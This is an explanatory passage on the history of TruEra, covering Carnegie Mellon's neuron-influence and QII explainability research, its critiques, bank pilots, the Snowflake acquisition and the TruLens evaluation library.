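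A more quantitative test used five ImageNet classes chosen at random. Leino and colleagues switched off neurons in a later layer, starting with the most influential, and measured how much the score for the correct label fell. Ranking the neurons by their average influence over a whole class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each photograph. That was not true of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, so the neurons seem to capture something photographs of a class have in common.

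The researchers then made "expert" classifiers from the same layer, which has 4,096 neurons. Each expert detects only one class of photograph. For each class, the researchers kept the neurons with the strongest positive and strongest negative influence and set the rest to zero. Recall is the share of a class's photographs that a classifier correctly identifies.

| Class | Recall of whole network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
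|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision, the share of accepted photographs that belong to the class, was 1.0 throughout. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the whole network. Experts made from the most active neurons needed at least half the layer to do so, which is good evidence that a neuron can be highly active without contributing much to the decision.

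The gains over the whole network are less convincing because the researchers tried many cut sizes and reported the ones with the best recall. Keeping the neurons that favour pelicans also makes "pelican" a more frequent answer, which makes high recall easier to reach. The activation experts had the same advantages, so the comparison between the two kinds of expert is fairer.

Leino and colleagues did not state whether they tested the experts on held-out photographs, but some of the test photographs probably came from the training data. For one class, they published the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 156 different cut sizes. The whole layer scored .69, the 32 neurons with the strongest positive influence scored .84, and the best expert, with 1,024 neurons, scored .94. Many of the other scores are exactly 142/219, which a classifier would get by accepting all 71 photographs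 of a class and 77 others by mistake. Most of the remaining scores also fit a class of 71, but ImageNet's validation set, the usual source of held-out photographs, has only 50 per class. The scores also suggest that the test used only about 150 photographs. If the other classes had similar tests, a precision of 1.0 is weak evidence that the experts would avoid false alarms across all 1,000 labels.

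The evidence also comes from one network and one dataset. Leino and colleagues mentioned three other datasets, including one on diabetic eye disease, in an abstract they posted in February 2018, but they reported only the ImageNet tests in the later version.

### Influence and attribution

Google researchers soon challenged the measure. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan described a network whose first step turns an input of 1 into −1 and whose next step passes that on unchanged. The output is −1, yet the influence of the last neuron is +1. They proposed a measure called conductance, which accounts for both how much a neuron's activation changes and how sensitive the output is to that activation. The conductances of the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

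They compared both measures with the effect of removing groups of neurons, called filters, one at a time. On an image network, the average correlation with the resulting change in the output was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for influence. On a network that judged whether reviews were positive or negative, it was 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for influence. Removing the ten most influential filters changed the image network's answer for only 5 of 100 photographs, whereas removing the filters with the highest conductance changed it after an average of 3.7 filters. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje later showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that conductance is equivalent to a form of Integrated Gradients applied to an inner layer, which makes it much easier to compute.

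Leino and colleagues replied that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, while attribution measures how much of the output the neuron accounts for. They saw no reason why influences should add up to a total. The distinction is sound, but the criticism still partly applies to their own experiment. They built the experts by setting neurons to zero, and the effect of that depends on a neuron's activation as well as on the derivative. Removing a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing, however large its influence. Conductance might have picked better experts, though neither group tested this.

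### From images to language

Datta and other Carnegie Mellon researchers extended the approach to BERT, a language model. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) traced influence along whole paths through the network, from an input word to the output. One of their grammar tests checked whether the model gave "is" a higher score than "are" in a sentence such as "the farmer that the neighbours love … tall". The quantity of interest was the score for the correct verb minus the score for the wrong one. There are too many paths to check all of them, so their program builds one layer by layer, each time adding the step that carries the most influence.

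Many researchers had tried to explain such models through attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Lu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the steps on the important paths went instead through skip connections, which copy a word's information straight to the next layer. They also found that when the subject was singular, BERT seemed to mistake "that" for a singular pronoun and use it as a clue to the verb, although in these sentences "that" only introduces a clause.

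A single neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, so by 2025 researchers often attributed the model's output to learned concepts instead. They trained a second network to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a large set. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each active concept affected later concepts and the final answer, and tested these estimates by changing concepts inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with one representing California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

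## How did the research become a company?

Datta and Sen began discussing their research with people in industry in late 2017 and continued for more than a year. Datta recalls in insideHPC's *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform* that responsible adoption of AI, including explainability and unfair bias, had become "a top-of-mind concern" for companies. Sen already knew one likely market from building machine-learning models for algorithmic trading.

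In late 2018 a mutual friend introduced them to Will Uppington, a member of the founding team at Bloomreach, which sells software to online retailers. Uppington had encountered the problem in business, where, according to TruEra's own history, users wanted to know why a model had made an unexpected prediction and nobody could adequately explain it with the existing tools.

The three founded AILens in early 2019. Greylock, a venture-capital firm, led a first investment round of $5.1 million that April, and the founders began full-time work in June. Greylock's Jerry Chen, who had known Uppington for more than twenty years, joined the board. Chen recalls in *Building Trust in AI* (2020) that he ended every conversation by asking Uppington to call him when Uppington started a company.

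The founders spent 14 months building a product with a few trial customers. They launched it publicly on 3 August 2020 under the name Truera, which they later spelled TruEra. The company then had about 15 employees, according to VentureBeat. That December it raised a second round of $12 million, as VentureBeat reported in *Truera raises $12 million for its AI explainability platform* (2020). This brought the total raised to $17.3 million, by the company's count in Wing's *Truera Raises $12M in Series A Funding*.

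Sen became chief technology officer. Datta served as president and chief scientist while on leave from Carnegie Mellon and left its faculty in 2022, according to his Snowflake staff biography, *Anupam Datta*.

### Patents

Carnegie Mellon applied for patents on some of the research. Trea's *Anupam Datta*, a list of Datta's patent filings, includes a 2018 university application on algorithmic transparency and a 2021 one on neural networks. *System and Method for Explaining the Behavior of Neural Networks*, the 2021 application by Leino, Sen and colleagues, claims the average-gradient formula for a neuron's influence and the construction of a smaller network from the most influential neurons, as in the pelican and chainsaw experiments. Its opening example is a bank that needs to tell a customer why a neural network refused a loan.

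Carnegie Mellon filed a provisional patent application in September 2018, before TruEra existed, and the full application a year later. The National Science Foundation and the US Air Force had funded the work, so the government has certain rights in the invention.

There appears to be no public record of a licence from Carnegie Mellon to the company, but one may exist, since such agreements are often private. Carnegie Mellon's *Company Creation* lists the university's current standard terms for a startup's exclusive licence to patented technology, which are 6% of the startup's equity and a 2% royalty. The university has revised these terms, so they are a poor guide to what it might have agreed in 2019.

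### Mortgage defaults at the Bank of England

In August 2019, two months after the founders went full-time, the Bank of England published *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a working paper that Datta and Sen wrote with Philippe Bracke and Carsten Jung. The paper uses QII to explain a machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default on their mortgages. Its catalogue entry lists both founders under Carnegie Mellon, not the company.

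The researchers trained the model on data from 6 million UK mortgages, then calculated QII scores for individual loans. They averaged thousands of these scores to see what drove the model's predictions overall. The main drivers included the current interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home). Jung and Bracke, who explained the study on the Bank's staff blog, identified the age of the mortgage as the most important driver. A simple linear model had much the same drivers overall, though the importance of the interest rate differed between the two models.

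Bracke and colleagues note that the results agree with earlier work in economics and finance, which suggests that the model had learned sensible patterns. The agreement does not show what causes people to default, because QII explains only a model's predictions.

The overall picture also hid significant differences in explanations between groups of loans, so the researchers used clustering to group loans with similar explanations. Jung and Bracke use a plot of default risk against interest rates to show why it is hard to extrapolate from the machine-learning model. In the linear model the points form a straight line, which an analyst can extend to estimate the risk at a rate of 10%, beyond the range of the data. The machine-learning model's points are scattered, with no line to extend. The researchers therefore ran simulations on unfamiliar data and concluded that "notable model uncertainties"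 remained.

Two other Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, later gave a further reason for caution. For *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), they created artificial datasets of 50,000 records with 50 inputs each, so that they knew how much each input really mattered. They trained four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods, including SHAP, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The methods ranked the inputs almost perfectly when the inputs were independent. With mildly correlated inputs (a median correlation of about 0.2), the typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and in some runs it was negative.

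Cickovic and Serafino did not test QII, but it relies on the same Shapley averaging as SHAP, and loan data contain many linked inputs, such as the amount borrowed and the monthly repayment. Their comparison is slightly unfair to the explanation methods because the true ranking came from the formula that generated the data, so a method could score badly for accurately describing a model that had learned something else. They recommend grouping related inputs and reporting one score per group, and directly testing how a model responds to "what if" changes.

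### The Standard Chartered pilot

Soon after its founding, the company won a pilot with Standard Chartered, an international bank that wanted to use machine learning for its main lending decisions. The bank announced the partnership the day after Truera's public launch. Standard Chartered's *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI assisted decision making* (2020) describes a test on a "challenger" credit model, one that a bank tries out against its existing method. The model combined traditional data with alternative data that clients had agreed to share.

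According to the bank, the software could identify which variables influenced a risk score and look for correlations that might make an apparently neutral variable a proxy for race or gender. These functions correspond to the two parts of the Carnegie Mellon definition of proxy use, influence and association, applied to a model's inputs. The announcement does not mention searching for proxies that a model builds internally from several inputs, which was the harder problem in the research.

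Standard Chartered's retail risk chief praised the team's "strong academic background", and the bank said it would develop the software further with Truera. According to Truera's launch post, the bank's model-risk staff used the platform to look for problems before they supported deploying the new credit models.

Neither the bank nor the company seems to have published a measured effect on bias. The only figure came from Sam Kumar, who ran analytics for the bank's retail business. In InformationWeek's *Unmasking the Black Box Problem of Machine Learning*, Kumar said that the model used about 140 pieces of data and that the bank could remove 20 to 30 of them "without material effect". Kumar also expected this to reduce some potential biases, because the bank does not hold the same data about every applicant. For example, a 22-year-old whose credit cards were in a parent's name may have little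 credit history.

The figure is good evidence that the software helped the bank simplify its model, but weak evidence about fairness. Inputs that barely affect a model's results cannot cause much bias overall, although they might matter for a few applicants. Comparing approval rates between groups before and after the change would have been more informative.

Shameek Kundu, the bank's group chief data officer, later joined TruEra as chief strategy officer and head of financial services, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. TruEra also gained customers outside finance. The Innovator names the publisher HarperCollins, the US Air Force and the beauty company Belcorp.

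### From influence measures to "model quality"

Truera built its product around an explanation engine called AI.Q. VentureBeat traced the platform to the founders' research on causality and cooperative game theory, the two ideas that QII combines. It worked with any model that accepts inputs and returns predictions through a programming interface, so it needed the same black-box access as QII.

The company built tools around this engine that let data scientists investigate a model's errors, compare candidate models and add comments for colleagues. They could also monitor a model for drift, which happens when the world changes and the patterns the model has learned no longer hold. Customers were especially interested in drift in 2020, because COVID-19 had made much of their older data a poor guide to current conditions.

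The product handled bias in three steps, which TruEra's *How to Measure and Debug Unfair Bias in ML* demonstrates on a credit model. The user measures whether the model treats a protected group differently, looks for the inputs responsible, and then tries to reduce the gap with suggested remedies such as removing inputs or rebalancing the training data. Users would need to measure again afterwards, because a retrained model can rely on a new proxy for the protected group, as the founders' income model did.

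Truera presented all this as a way to improve "model quality". Its launch post defines this as whatever a model needs to achieve its business goals, and lists six elements: accuracy, explainability, performance on new data, fairness, reliability and fit with a company's workflow. Privacy, a main concern of the Carnegie Mellon group, is not on the list. Datta had earlier wanted explanations to "inform fixes to the system to avoid future violations", as quoted in *Cornell, Carnegie Researchers Aim to Hold Computers Accountable for Their Decisions* (Bolkan, 2017).

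Datta told VentureBeat that the company's commercial aim and the goal of preventing social harm were "well-aligned". Datta said it "wasn't like either-or" because the methods that guard against harm also produce better models. This is plausible when bias comes from a mistake, such as a model relying on a meaningless quirk in the data. Correcting the mistake can make decisions both fairer and more accurate.

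Making a model fairer can make it less accurate when an unfair pattern really does predict the outcome, so the researchers designed their program for repairing proxies to limit the loss of accuracy. A business may also care most about its most profitable customers. In its launch post, Truera advised companies to check a model's quality for "high value segments", which may not include the people most at risk of unfair treatment.

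### Who runs the audit

AdFisher had examined Google's ads without Google's cooperation. TruEra sold its tools to the organisations that owned the models, so the owner chose what to test and whether to publish the results. The Carnegie Mellon group had worked with a system's owner before, on Microsoft's Bing, and had expected both owners and outsiders to use QII. The Kurzweil Library's *How to make opaque AI decisionmaking accountable* reported in 2016 that an organisation could use QII to check its own system or a regulator could use it to look for discrimination. The Bank of England study came closest to use by a regulator, but the researchers trained their own model instead of inspecting one that a lender was using.

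Others had argued for scrutiny from outside. Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithmic Accountability* discusses reverse engineering by journalists as well as transparency by an algorithm's owner. Its cases include price discrimination by online shops. Upturn and Omidyar Network's *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* examined efforts to scrutinise such systems through civil-society groups and the law. Omidyar Network commissioned the work and wanted people to have more control over the decisions that affect them.

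A tool whose results only the model's owner sees does little for that goal. In the Standard Chartered pilot, for example, credit applicants learned that the bank had looked for bias, but not how much it found. An owner can also choose not to investigate. VentureBeat cites a McKinsey survey in which 39% of executives said their companies recognised the risk of unexplainable AI, but only 21% said they were actively addressing it.

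Outside audits have the opposite weakness. The AdFisher researchers could publish whatever they found, but they never learned why men saw more of the coaching ads. A model's owner, using a tool like TruEra's, can run the model on any input and trace such a gap to its source. Public accountability therefore requires outsiders who can demand answers from insiders able to find them.

### Claims about the technology

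In its launch post, Truera said that its team had "invented many of the key AI explainability methods" and that AI.Q was the fastest and most accurate way to explain models across the widest range of business uses. It also said that open-source methods had come later and fell short on speed, accuracy and range. Truera gave no figures in the post but promised more details. The company does not appear to have published a benchmark that would let outsiders check these claims.

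The claim to have come first is only partly right, because QII preceded SHAP but not the work of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. In a comparison on neural networks, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their own measure did better than the founders', but the comparison predates AI.Q and did not test the company's software.

### TruLens and Snowflake

TruLens, an open-source library from TruEra, brought the neural-network research to the public. It began as a tool for explaining neural networks, including the influence of their internal neurons. Reini, Kurokawa and colleagues' *TruLens 2.8.1* (2026) still lists Klas Leino, the first author of the pelican experiments, among its contributors.

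When businesses began to build applications on large language models, TruEra gave TruLens a new job. Many of these applications search a company's documents for relevant passages and then ask a language model to write an answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. TruEra proposed three checks, which it called the RAG Triad:

- **Context relevance:** whether the passages bear on the question.
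- **Groundedness:** whether the passages support the answer.
- **Answer relevance:** whether the answer addresses the question.

TruLens typically has another language model, called a judge, score each one. Suppose a customer asks how long a refund takes, the search finds the right policy, and the application answers "five days" when the policy says ten. The passage and the answer are both relevant, but the answer is not grounded in the passage, so the developer knows to check the writing step rather than the search. This differs from measuring influence because the judge assesses what the application produced without changing any inputs.

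Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data in the cloud, announced in May 2024 that it was acquiring TruEra's platform. It wanted tools for evaluating and monitoring AI applications, and its announcement named bias, false statements and toxic language as risks the platform could help identify. All three founders joined Snowflake. Snowflake told investors that the deal covered "certain technology assets" and the hiring of key employees. VentureBeat's *Snowflake acquires TruEra to deliver LLM observability inside data cloud* reports that the terms were undisclosed.

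In July 2024, after the sale, Snowflake filed a patent application with Datta as an inventor. The system it describes compares a model's performance on two groups, uses QII to find the inputs behind any large gap, and retrains the model. A US patent examiner rejected the application as an abstract idea and also cited the 2016 QII paper against it. Prosecution Insights' *Determining Bias-Causing Features of a Machine Learning Model* showed the application as still pending in April 2026.

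Snowflake kept TruLens open source and refocused it on AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Checking only an agent's final answer can miss a poor plan or a badly chosen tool, so TruLens records each step for judges to score. In 2025 Datta, Sen and colleagues introduced Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action), which assesses whether an agent's plan suits its goal and whether its actions follow the plan. The TruLens team reports that the method caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%) that people had marked in records of agents' work, compared with 55% for an earlier judge. These figures don't account for false alarms.

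TruLens (2026) warns developers that a judge may rank answers in roughly the right order but consistently score them too high, and recommends checking the judge's scores against human labels. TruLens reached version 2.8.1 in May 2026 and has since reached 2.12. It can now also record the work of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and its about 20 built-in measures include one for stereotyping. Datta leads AI research at Snowflake, focusing on the evaluation, optimisation and security of agents, and teaches a course on trustworthy AI at Stanford.
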